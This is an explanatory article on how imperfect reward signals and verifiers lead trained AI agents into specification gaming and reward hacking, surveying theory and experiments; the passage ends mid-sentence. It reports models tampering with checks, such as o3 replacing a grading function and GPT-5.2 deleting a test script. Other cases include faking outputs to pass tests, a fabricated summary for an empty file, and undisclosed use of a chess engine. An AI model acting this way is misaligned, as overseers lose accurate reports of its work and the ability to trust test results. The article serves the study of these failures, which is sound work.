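# Proxy objectives and agent behaviour: how weak feedback signals shape what an AI agent learns to do

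## How an agent learns from a score

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. AI developers use the method to turn language models, which start out as predictors of text, into systems that answer questions, solve mathematics problems and work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The score is a stand-in, usually imperfect, for what the developers want. For example, a test suite may pass a broken program, or a rater may like a wrong answer. The effect of such errors on training has become a research subject of its own. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automated scoring.

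### One training step

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*. For any *prompt* (a question or an instruction), the policy gives each possible *response* a probability and draws one response according to those probabilities. The *reward* is the number given to that response. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT this way. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. A training run repeats this step many times. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 10,400 steps for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question. During the run, the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

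When the model works as an agent, the "response" is a whole episode of work. The coding agent in *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, has a single tool for running shell commands inside a sandbox (a sealed-off computer). It may use this tool tens or hundreds of times on one task. The task's tests then run on the state the agent leaves behind, and the reward is 1.0 if all of them pass and 0.0 otherwise. This one number covers the entire episode and does not show how the agent got the tests to pass.

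### Why designers train on a proxy

The *true reward* is the score a perfect judge would give each response for how well it served the designers' purpose. The *proxy reward* is the score that training uses. Designers settle for a proxy because the true reward is often impossible to write down or too expensive to collect.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to state either goal as a formula over the robot's sensor readings. A person can recognise a clean table, of course, but a learning system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying someone to score all of it is out of the question. So the researchers had people judge a small sample. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and said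 which they preferred. A second neural network, the *reward model*, learned to predict those choices. It gives each moment of a clip a number, r, and treats the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 as

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(sum of r over clip 1) / [exp(sum of r over clip 1) + exp(sum of r over clip 2)].

The agent then trained on the reward model's scores. The experiments with human raters took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time per task, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. This saves a lot of human time, but it means the agent learns from a prediction of what a contractor would say about a two-second clip.

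Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same idea to a general-purpose language model. Forty contractors wrote model answers for the system to imitate, then ranked its outputs. The researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings, using about 33,000 prompts, and trained the language model to score highly on it. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without this training. A flawed proxy can still be very useful, which is why people still use them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that theirs measured the preferences of their own labellers and researchers, not any broader notion of human values.

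The same substitution happens in mathematics and code, even though answers there are right or wrong. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a hypothetical checker that is always correct from the less expensive, imperfect one that replaces it in training, because the perfect one is often too expensive or technically infeasible. For example, a test suite can try only some of the inputs a program must handle correctly.

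### Kinds of checker

A *checker*, or verifier, assigns the score. The simplest kind compares the final answer in a response with an answer key. For code, the checker runs the program against unit tests, which are small trials with known correct results. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, for training on such automated checks. Its RLVR dataset held roughly 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with an answer key and half instructions whose constraints a short program could test. Where no key or test exists, designers may ask another language model to judge the response, or train a reward model on human preferences as above. They can also use people's ratings directly, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users to its reward signals. One training run can combine several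 of these methods. The final DeepSeek-R1 model learned mathematics from answer matching, programming from test cases and general helpfulness from a reward model, although *DeepSeek-R1* describes dependable reward models as hard to build for tasks such as writing.

Each kind of checker discards information, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likens them all to lossy compression. A reward model reduces varied, context-dependent human judgements to one number, a model judge passes on another model's approximation of those judgements, and an answer matcher ignores the reasoning that led to the answer. Designers usually choose which loss to accept based on cost. Model judges came into use largely because human labels are expensive at scale. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of that method, model judges can match human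 feedback on tasks such as summarisation at much lower cost, but any bias or overconfidence in the judge can distort the trained model's objective.

### From marks to learning: group-relative training

A mark of 1 or 0 means little until the training method turns it into a change in the model. Many of the experiments on flawed checkers use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method trains a second large network to estimate how well the model should expect to do, so that a score counts as good or bad relative to that expectation. GRPO does without the second network. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the group's own average serves as the expectation. Each response gets an *advantage*:

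advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

The standard deviation here is the population version, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean over all the responses. A positive advantage makes the response more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely.

If four responses score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5. Every score is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The two accepted responses get (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and the two rejected ones get −1.

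Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answer is 79.637, with four responses to each question. Suppose a checker accepts any number within 1% of the correct answer and misreads decimal commas. It might mark the model's four responses to this question as follows.

| Response | Final answer | True reward | Proxy reward | Advantage in training | Advantage under a perfect judge |
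|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79.637 | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | 79.6 | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| C | −661.119 (stopped after the subtraction) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| D | 79,637 (correct, with a decimal comma) | 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

Response B is a *false positive* (or accepted error), a wrong response that the checker accepts. It gets the same +1 as the correct response A, so training makes answers like B more likely to the same degree. Response D is a *false negative*, a correct response that the checker rejects, so training makes answers like it less likely, as it does for C. The false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the checker accepts, here one of two. The false negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects, also one of two. The average proxy reward and the average true reward are both 0.5, so the averages alone don't reveal that half the marks are wrong.

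GRPO applies one advantage to every token (word or piece of a word) in the response. If response A reached 79.637 through two slips that happened to cancel out, training reinforces the slips as well. Gupta and Joshi point out that the true reward is a choice, so whether this counts as an error depends on what the designers wanted. A's score is correct if they wanted a correct final answer, but A is also a false positive if they wanted sound reasoning.

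The size of an advantage depends on how rare acceptance is. With k accepted responses in a group of G, the formula gives +√((G − k)/k) for each accepted response and −√(k/(G − k)) for each rejected one. If only one response in four passes, it gets about +1.73 and the other three get about −0.58 each. If three pass, each gets only about +0.58. Training therefore reinforces a wrong response more strongly when it is the only one accepted on a hard question than when it is accepted on an easy question where most responses pass.

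When all four responses pass or all four fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is 0. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that when scores are 1 or 0, the GRPO update on one prompt equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by a direction that points from the rejected responses towards the accepted ones. For a group of G responses with k accepted, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, so an evenly split group changes the model most and a unanimous group does not change it. If the checker accepts each response independently with probability p, a group is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For four responses, that is 12.5% when p is 0.5 and 81% when p is 0.95. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups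 of eight.

Silent groups, in which every answer gets the same score, waste computation even when the checker is perfect. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, discards them and samples more prompts until the batch contains only groups with mixed scores. An imperfect checker causes a worse problem, because it can leave errors uncorrected. If it accepts all four answers in a group but three are wrong, the group provides no training signal to improve on that question, just as if all four were right.

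GRPO's arithmetic uses only the marks that answers receive, whether or not those marks are correct. In Gupta and Joshi's idealised analysis, GRPO raises the success rate on any right-or-wrong reward. They conclude that it amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives.

### Seeing both rewards

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) explain in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that RLVR maximises the probability, averaged over prompts, that the checker accepts a response. This is the sum of the probability of a correct response and the probability of an accepted error. Training can increase the sum by increasing either one, even while the probability of a correct response falls.

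Moya and colleagues proved that a developer cannot detect this from the training logs alone, even if the logs contain every prompt, response, score and parameter. Two situations can have the same checker and the same starting model, but differ in whether all the responses the checker accepts are correct or some are wrong. Correctness does not affect the scores, so the scores, the updates and the later responses have the same distribution in both situations. Any alarm computed from the logs must therefore go off equally often in both. The proof assumes that the checker never rejects a correct response and that the logs contain no other information about correctness. A person who reads the responses and can do the sums adds such information.

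For this reason, researchers can plot the proxy reward and the true reward side by side only where they have a judge they trust. Arithmetic and logic puzzles make such a judge easy to build, because a short program can compute or confirm the answer, and Egashira and colleagues chose decimal sums for that reason. They started with an exact checker, built known flaws into a copy, and trained models on the flawed copy's scores. At each step, the exact checker scored the same 256 responses. They call the flawed copy's average score the *verifier reward* and the exact checker's average the *oracle reward*, which correspond to the proxy and true rewards in the table above. Gupta and Joshi recommend that every study report an oracle reward beside the training reward. Most of the training tasks in their survey are mathematical, so the cleanest measurements come from tasks much simpler than a coding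 agent's work in a sandbox.

Such experiments can establish how a flaw in a check turns into a habit. The checker in the example accepts 79.6 for 79.637. A model trained on its marks might still learn to add correctly, since correct answers also pass, or it might learn to round and stop improving once every rough answer passes. Some flaws are random, so no habit can exploit them. Others follow a pattern that a model can learn to trigger, and the model may then end up with behaviour that passes the check but fails its purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. A developer who finds a flaw in a check therefore needs to know what the agent will learn to do because of it, as well as how often it produces a wrong mark.

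## Meeting the letter of a check and missing its purpose

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner define specification gaming as behaviour that scores highly on the evaluation but that the developers or users did not intend. Their paper, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), tests AI models in eight settings. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had earlier defined it, in *Specification gaming* (2020), as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

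One of the eight settings shows how the conditions work together. A model at a command line has to complete a set of tasks, each described in its own text file, and save its answers in a results file, but one of the text files is empty. The user has said that a script will check the work, and the script checks only that every task has an answer in the right basic format. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed the empty file, read the script and made up a summary of an article that did not exist. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count this as gaming because the answer passed and nothing in it revealed that the task description was missing. They would not have counted it if the model had written "the file was empty" in the results, even if the script had accepted that answer too.

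Many writers call all such behaviour *reward hacking*, but the term is more useful for specification gaming that training rewards and so makes more frequent. The blog post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* explains why the difference matters. A flawed training reward can teach a model to flatter people, even when there is no test to cheat on. A model can also cheat on a test described in its prompt when no reward has favoured cheating. For example, it may have learned persistence on fairly scored tasks and carried it too far, although this explanation is still speculative. An agent gaming a test is therefore not enough evidence that a bad reward taught it to do so.

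### A boat, a brick and a Go move

CoastRunners is a computer game in which boats race around a course. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, but not for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained on those points, assuming they would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

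In the second case, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack one Lego brick on another. Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, found that the arm learned nothing when rewarded only for the finished stack, because random movements almost never produced one. They added smaller rewards along the way, including 0.25 once the first brick was at least 3 cm above the table, reasoning that it could only be that high if the arm was holding it. In one version they calculated the reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down. In another version the arm picked up the brick but didn't stack it, because stacking would have interrupted the reward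 for holding it.

AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, also made a move that nobody expected. In March 2016 it played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game it played a move called a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge, although Go teachers allow this only on the third or fourth line. David Silver, who was there with the DeepMind team, recalls in Dharna, Lu and colleagues' *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo had calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose the move, according to the professional player Fan Hui on Google Arts & Culture. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page quotes Lee as saying that it changed his mind about whether the program was creative.

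All three solutions were new to the people who set the task, and all three scored well. Dharna and colleagues, who collected 26 stories of this kind, conclude that the same optimisation process drives both the breakthroughs and the exploits. So novelty can't explain why the boat is a failure and Move 37 a triumph. Gaming doesn't require novelty, and Krakovna and colleagues compare it to a student copying a classmate's homework.

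The cases differ in what people wanted. AlphaGo's designers wanted a program that wins at Go by legal moves, and Move 37 was a legal move that helped it win. Popov's team wanted a stack of bricks but got one upside-down brick. The same behaviour with the same score can be a success for one purpose and a failure for another. Researchers often use computer games only to test whether an algorithm can maximise a given score, and for them a boat that circles for points is a success. It was a failure for OpenAI, which wanted to measure how well its systems raced.

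Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped brick and Move 37 on one spectrum and write that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". That is true for an observer who has only the behaviour and the score. The designers could tell them apart because they knew what they had hoped for. The distinction is hard to draw when nobody has said, or perhaps even decided, what counts as doing the task properly.

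### Goodhart, Campbell and Kerr

Economists and social scientists described the problem long before AI researchers did. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave *Goodhart's law* its popular form in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Campbell's law*, which the social scientist Donald Campbell formulated around the same time as Goodhart or a little earlier, adds that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is on people to corrupt it.

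The management scholar Steven Kerr came closest to describing the designer's side of the problem in his 1975 paper "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". One of his examples was the university that hopes for good teaching but rewards publications. A lecturer who neglects students to write papers may just be doing what the university rewards, without cheating or being especially cunning.

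### Neighbouring failures

Kerr's folly corresponds to *reward misspecification*, a mismatch between the proxy reward and the true reward. This is a fault in the score, and it exists before any agent has done anything. The CoastRunners points were a poor measure of racing on the day OpenAI chose them. Whether the fault leads to gaming depends on the agent as well. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate exploit for a slight misspecification, while a poorer algorithm misses it and ends up closer to what the designer wanted. (There is also a formal version of the question: *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward.)

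An agent can also change the score itself, which is called *reward tampering*. Krakovna and colleagues give the extreme example of an advanced system that hijacks the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value. Milder versions already occur. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI models, describes a programming task in which OpenAI's o3 replaced the grading function with one that always reports success. Strictly speaking, o3 tampered with a check rather than a reward, because models receive no reward for their scores in METR's evaluations.

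*SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI agents, describes two cases that show where tampering begins. GPT-5 Mini could not compile the database program SQLite, so it read the test file and wrote a fake program that gave the right replies to the specific queries in the tests. This is gaming without tampering, since the tests ran as written. GPT-5.2 spent 15 turns failing to set up a server and then deleted the test script, which is tampering. Deleting a test does not guarantee a pass, but tampering that does bring a high score meets both conditions for specification gaming and is best seen as a special case of it.

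In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent learns the wrong goal even though its score rewards the right one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, as the designers intended. But the coin was at the far right of every training level, so running to the right earned the same points as going for the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

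It still avoided the obstacles as skilfully as before. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), trained a similar agent on 100,000 levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, barely more than the 55.50% for a baseline that only moved right and sometimes jumped. In the original experiment, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more often, with no change to the reward.

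The boat and the coin agent each pursued something other than what their designers wanted, but a designer could tell the two failures apart from the scores alone. The boat's score was high while it misbehaved, so the score needed fixing. The coin agent's score fell as soon as it ran past a coin, so the score was working and the problem was the choice of training levels. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that an agent can have both faults if its designers specify the goal badly and it also generalises badly. The paper describes reward tampering as a possible kind of goal misgeneralisation, which makes sense if the agent has learned to pursue the reward signal itself.

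An incompetent agent also scores badly, but its behaviour shows no sign of a goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always took the wrong order, the agent competently followed it around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. Only the second failure is goal misgeneralisation. It also lowered the score more, because an agent that is merely stuck collects few penalties.

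The last related case is an honest misreading of an ambiguous instruction. Suppose a pupil brings a calculator to an arithmetic test whose rules do not mention calculators. The pupil scores highly in a way the teacher did not intend, so the behaviour meets both conditions for specification gaming. Few people would call it cheating if the pupil thought the test was about getting answers. Cheating implies that the pupil knew better, but neither condition requires such knowledge. Leaving knowledge out suits the case of the boat, which, as METR remarks, had no general knowledge of what the objects in its game represented or how people meant it to be played, but it is awkward for language models, which can often say quite accurately what a user wants.

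### The chess engine and "your ability"

Chess has become a favourite test of whether language models cheat. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told models to win against a chess engine that plays far better than they do. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek R1 often hacked the game by default, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after being told that normal play would not work. Critics objected that the models were told to win but not how, and that editing a game file is ordinary for a programmer.

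In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (November 2026), Minh Hoang tested how much the prompt's wording matters by repeating another researcher's experiment with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The prompt described the test as an evaluation of "your ability to play chess" against the best chess algorithms. In each run, Astra played one game as white, and only a win scored. Astra could use the chess engine Stockfish, and the prompt did not forbid it. Astra used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned it in its final output.

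Hoang then changed "your ability" to "your own ability" and linked the phrase to a short file. The file defined the phrase as the capacity to do a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning, but still did not forbid engines. In all five games, Astra opened the file first, did not use Stockfish, and lost. To find the smallest clarification that would work, Hoang tried 41 wordings three times each, then ran the five most promising for ten new games.

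| Wording | Games in which Astra used the engine |
|---|---|
| "your ability" | 20 of 20 |
| "your own ability", with the full definition in a file | 0 of 5 |
| "your own reasoning", with no file | 1 of 10 |
| file containing only "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| file containing only "Your own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| file containing only "Your own ability means reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| file containing only "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

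The samples are small, but the effect is large. If Astra had still been using the engine in half its games, it would have gone five games without it only about 3% of the time. Across the five shorter wordings, it used the engine in 4 of 50 games.

### Is the concept ill-defined?

Hoang argues that Astra may have taken "your ability" to include the tools in its environment, a natural reading for a model that OpenAI trained to use tools. Results from the original prompt could not show whether Astra failed to infer an unstated rule or knowingly broke it. Hoang concedes that a test of chess ability reasonably implies that the model should choose its own moves.

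*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a prompt as a lossy projection of what the user has in mind, which leaves out unstated requirements, constraints the user took for granted, and alternatives the user had already rejected. An agent that exploits those gaps is gaming the prompt, but an agent that fills them with a wrong guess may well do exactly the same thing. If intent is mostly unstated, an observer will often be unable to tell gaming from a legitimate reading.

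I think "ill-defined" is too strong for most of these cases, because the people who set the task had an intention even if they didn't state it. Anyone who sets a test of chess ability can say afterwards whether a game played by Stockfish was what they wanted. The two conditions don't explain why the agent did it, but researchers have found several ways to get evidence about that.

One way to judge such cases is to see whether the agent discloses what it did. The data-entry test with the empty file depends on this, since a model that admits the file was empty has not misled anyone. Astra's silence about Stockfish counts only slightly against it, because an agent that sincerely believed engines were allowed might see no reason to mention one, and the prompt included no question about how Astra had chosen its moves.

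Another test is to ask the agent whether the user would object. METR did this with o3 after a task that called for fast code. The model's program had searched the computer's memory for the answer the grader had already worked out, and had disabled the grader's mechanism for timing the program. METR asked o3 ten times whether this fitted the user's intention, and it said no every time. On some other tasks it reliably said that its exploit was what the user wanted, so the question does distinguish between cases. But the model answers after it has acted, so it may recognise a problem someone points out even if that problem played no part in its choice of action. Hoang does not report asking Astra this question.

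The most informative test is to clarify the instruction and see what changes. Astra largely stopped using the engine, as one would expect from a model that had misread the task. METR tested o3 on a task that asks for a faster version of a training script, adding one of four instructions to the prompt and running each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference. Most runs still included a plan to cheat, which ambiguity can hardly explain.

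A change in conduct, however, is weaker evidence than a failure to change. A driver who slows down on seeing a speed camera probably knew the limit all along. Astra may have learned from Hoang's definition what the phrase meant, or it may have taken the definition as a sign that the tester cared about engines and would be looking for them. The results fit either explanation. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found similarly mixed results when they explicitly told models not to use particular exploits. Gaming fell almost to zero in a setting where a model could meet its sales quota by recording invalid sales, but it fell much less in coding tasks with a faulty test.

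Comparing agents that have read the same instructions also helps, because if everyone misreads a task, the task is probably unclear. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say their settings may contain ambiguities they missed, but in most settings at least one model rarely gamed, which suggests that models could work out the intended behaviour. METR paid people to attempt its tasks, gave them a financial incentive to score well, and knows of only one who exploited a task the way the models did.

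On this evidence, Astra's 20 games were specification gaming, assuming the tester wanted to measure unaided play, but nobody has shown that Astra knowingly cheated. The difference may not matter much to a user. Brendan Long, replying to Hoang, compared such a model to a genie that grants wishes only as precisely as they are worded. Hoang could try 41 phrasings to see which one worked, but someone relying on an agent for real work needs to know beforehand that it will do what they meant.

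The difference would matter even less in training, where only the score counts. Under Hoang's grading, the 19 engine wins would have received full reward whether or not Astra had misunderstood the task, and the five games it played honestly would have received none.

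## When optimising a proxy lowers true performance

Training on a flawed score does not always make an agent worse. Ouyang and colleagues trained a language model on a proxy they knew to be incomplete, and people still preferred the result. The common argument that optimising a proxy does harm has three premises:

1. The proxy and the true reward disagree about some behaviour.
2. Optimising the proxy moves the agent towards that behaviour.
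3. By the true reward, the agent does worse there than where it started.

Training leaves the designers worse off only if all three conditions hold. Almost any imperfect proxy meets the first, but whether the other two hold depends on what the errors are like and where the agent starts.

### Almost every proxy gets some comparison wrong

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the first premise into a definition. (Their paper also appeared as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*.) Write J(π) for the *return* of a policy π, meaning the total reward it can expect. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

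J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

A designer who switched from π to π′ because the score went up would make things worse.

In one example, a robot can clean any of three rooms. Each clean room has a true value and a proxy value, and the robot's true and proxy returns are the sums of these values over the rooms it cleans.

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? | A comparison the proxy gets wrong |
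|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone (proxy 1, true 1) scores above bedroom and kitchen (proxy 0, true 2) |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom (proxy 2, true 2.5) score above kitchen alone (proxy 1, true 3) |

The proxy in the top row leaves out the kitchen but never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. According to Skalse and colleagues, leaving details out is safe here as long as the omitted details together matter no more than any single detail the proxy includes.

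That holds only while the robot makes a firm yes-or-no choice about each room. If it can also choose at random, the top-row proxy becomes hackable. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 1.5. If it switches to always cleaning only the attic, its proxy return rises to 1 and its true return falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. If the agent may use any *stochastic* policy (one that chooses actions by chance), an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same return. The proof uses the fact that return is a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each state, where the weights are how often the policy takes that action there (its *visit counts*). If two such sums rank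 policies differently and neither is constant, some small change in the visit counts raises one and lowers the other. An agent that can adjust its probabilities freely can always make that change. The result still holds if the agent is limited to policies that score almost perfectly on the proxy, or to policies that are almost deterministic, because small changes in every direction remain possible.

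If the agent has only a finite list of policies, as the yes-or-no robot does, then any true reward has an unhackable proxy that differs from it and still distinguishes between some policies. You can find one by gradually changing the true reward until two policies are about to swap places in the ranking, and stopping where they tie. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in this theorem, which fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on one straight line. Along a line, a reward can only rise, fall or stay constant, so two rewards that both vary must agree on every comparison or on none. The paper also extends the theory to agents that plan or train in a simulated world. If the set of policies is large enough, an imperfect simulation will almost inevitably put some pair of them in the wrong order, even with a perfect reward, and having only a finite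 list no longer guarantees a way to avoid this.

A language model falls between the two cases. It samples words at random, but it has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible texts, so it cannot vary every probability independently. Skalse and colleagues show by example that some infinite sets of policies with this kind of restriction give the same result as the first case, while others give the same result as the second.

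Their definition is also very strict, as they acknowledge. It treats a tiny loss the same as a disaster, and it includes behaviour that no agent would find. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable just because solving climate change would be worth more than clean dishes but earn no points, even though a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change.

### Neglected goals that compete for resources

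Getting one comparison wrong may do very little harm. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when the harm grows without limit. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, the proxy includes only some of them, and all the attributes draw on the same limited resources.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. Suppose, for illustration, that the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and that no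 attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first because the feed starts with too little revenue and engagement. Past the midpoint, the trade-off gets steadily worse. When revenue is at 7 and diversity at 1, a small gain in revenue reduces diversity by about seven times as much. The system ends up below where it started, so the third premise holds, but only because the system kept optimising. If the designers had stopped it midway, they would have gained four points.

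The loss in this example is small because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that in other worlds, optimising the proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level. This requires that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state, and that at least one neglected attribute can fall very low. Diminishing returns on every attribute satisfy the first condition, given some technical assumptions. The agent must also keep optimising until the proxy approaches its highest attainable value.

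The theorem does not hold if the agent can leave the neglected attributes exactly as they were. Every gain on a suitable proxy then also improves true performance. This is hard to achieve in practice because nobody has a complete list of the things the agent should leave alone.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar result by measuring how much information a proxy carries about the true reward. Unless that amount is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy brings about a catastrophe. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy improves on present performance, however little information designers can convey. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law.

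### How much damage a few errors can do

A proxy could be right almost everywhere and still be dangerous if the agent seeks out the exceptions. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that see a reward between 0 and 1 in each state, where a few of those rewards are wrong. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum score.

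One proof shows that two corrupted states can be enough for almost the worst possible outcome. With n states whose rewards might be wrong, the agent can lose an average of 1 − 1/n of reward per step compared with an agent that knows the true rewards. For n = 10, that is 0.9 out of a possible 1. The environment in the proof is otherwise easy, since the agent can reach any state, stay there, and find high rewards in many places.

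An agent can suffer the same loss even if it knows about the corruption and tries to work out the true rewards. If it visits every state and settles on the one that looks best, that state might really be the worst, worth 1/n, while the state that looks worst is really worth 1. The agent would see the same rewards in a world without corruption, where the true rewards differ in only those two states. Everitt and colleagues show that learning about a state without being in it, for example from a person's careful evaluation, can solve this problem. With at most q corrupted states, the agent can recover the true rewards if it can observe each state from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states, since most of those observations must then be right.

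This is a worst-case result for agents that explore everything, whereas a language model cannot try every possible response. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified model with a single prompt and no sampling noise. They found that if the proxy is wrong only about responses that the model almost never gives at the start, training on the proxy produces nearly the same model as training on the true reward. The same error can therefore be harmless for one model but harmful for another that gives the affected response more often. The guarantee also weakens exponentially as training continues, so it is of little use for very long runs.

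Some errors in a reward model even help training. Suppose a model often gives a half-right answer and rarely gives the fully right one. If the half-right answer gets the partial credit it deserves, training can make that answer so common that progress stalls for an arbitrarily long time. Wrongly giving it a low score steers the model away from it and can speed up learning. Shang and colleagues tested ways of rating reward models that accounted for the likely harm of each error. These usually predicted the trained model's performance better than a plain count of errors, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

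### Extreme errors and the KL penalty

Designers who train on human preferences often try to keep the model away from unfamiliar errors by penalising it for departing from the starting model. The usual measure of departure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For a new policy π and a starting policy π₀, it is

KL(π‖π₀) = sum over all responses y of π(y) × log[π(y)/π₀(y)].

The KL divergence is zero if the new and old policies are identical, and large if the new policy often gives responses that the old one rarely gave. Training maximises the average proxy reward minus β × KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

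In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked when this protects the true reward. They treated the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and looked at how common extreme errors are among the starting model's responses. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Financial returns, with their occasional enormous gains and losses, are an example. An error is *light-tailed* if the chance falls at least as fast as some exponential, as it does for a normal distribution.

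Suppose a new policy behaves as before, except that a fraction 10/t of the time it chooses a response whose error exceeds t.

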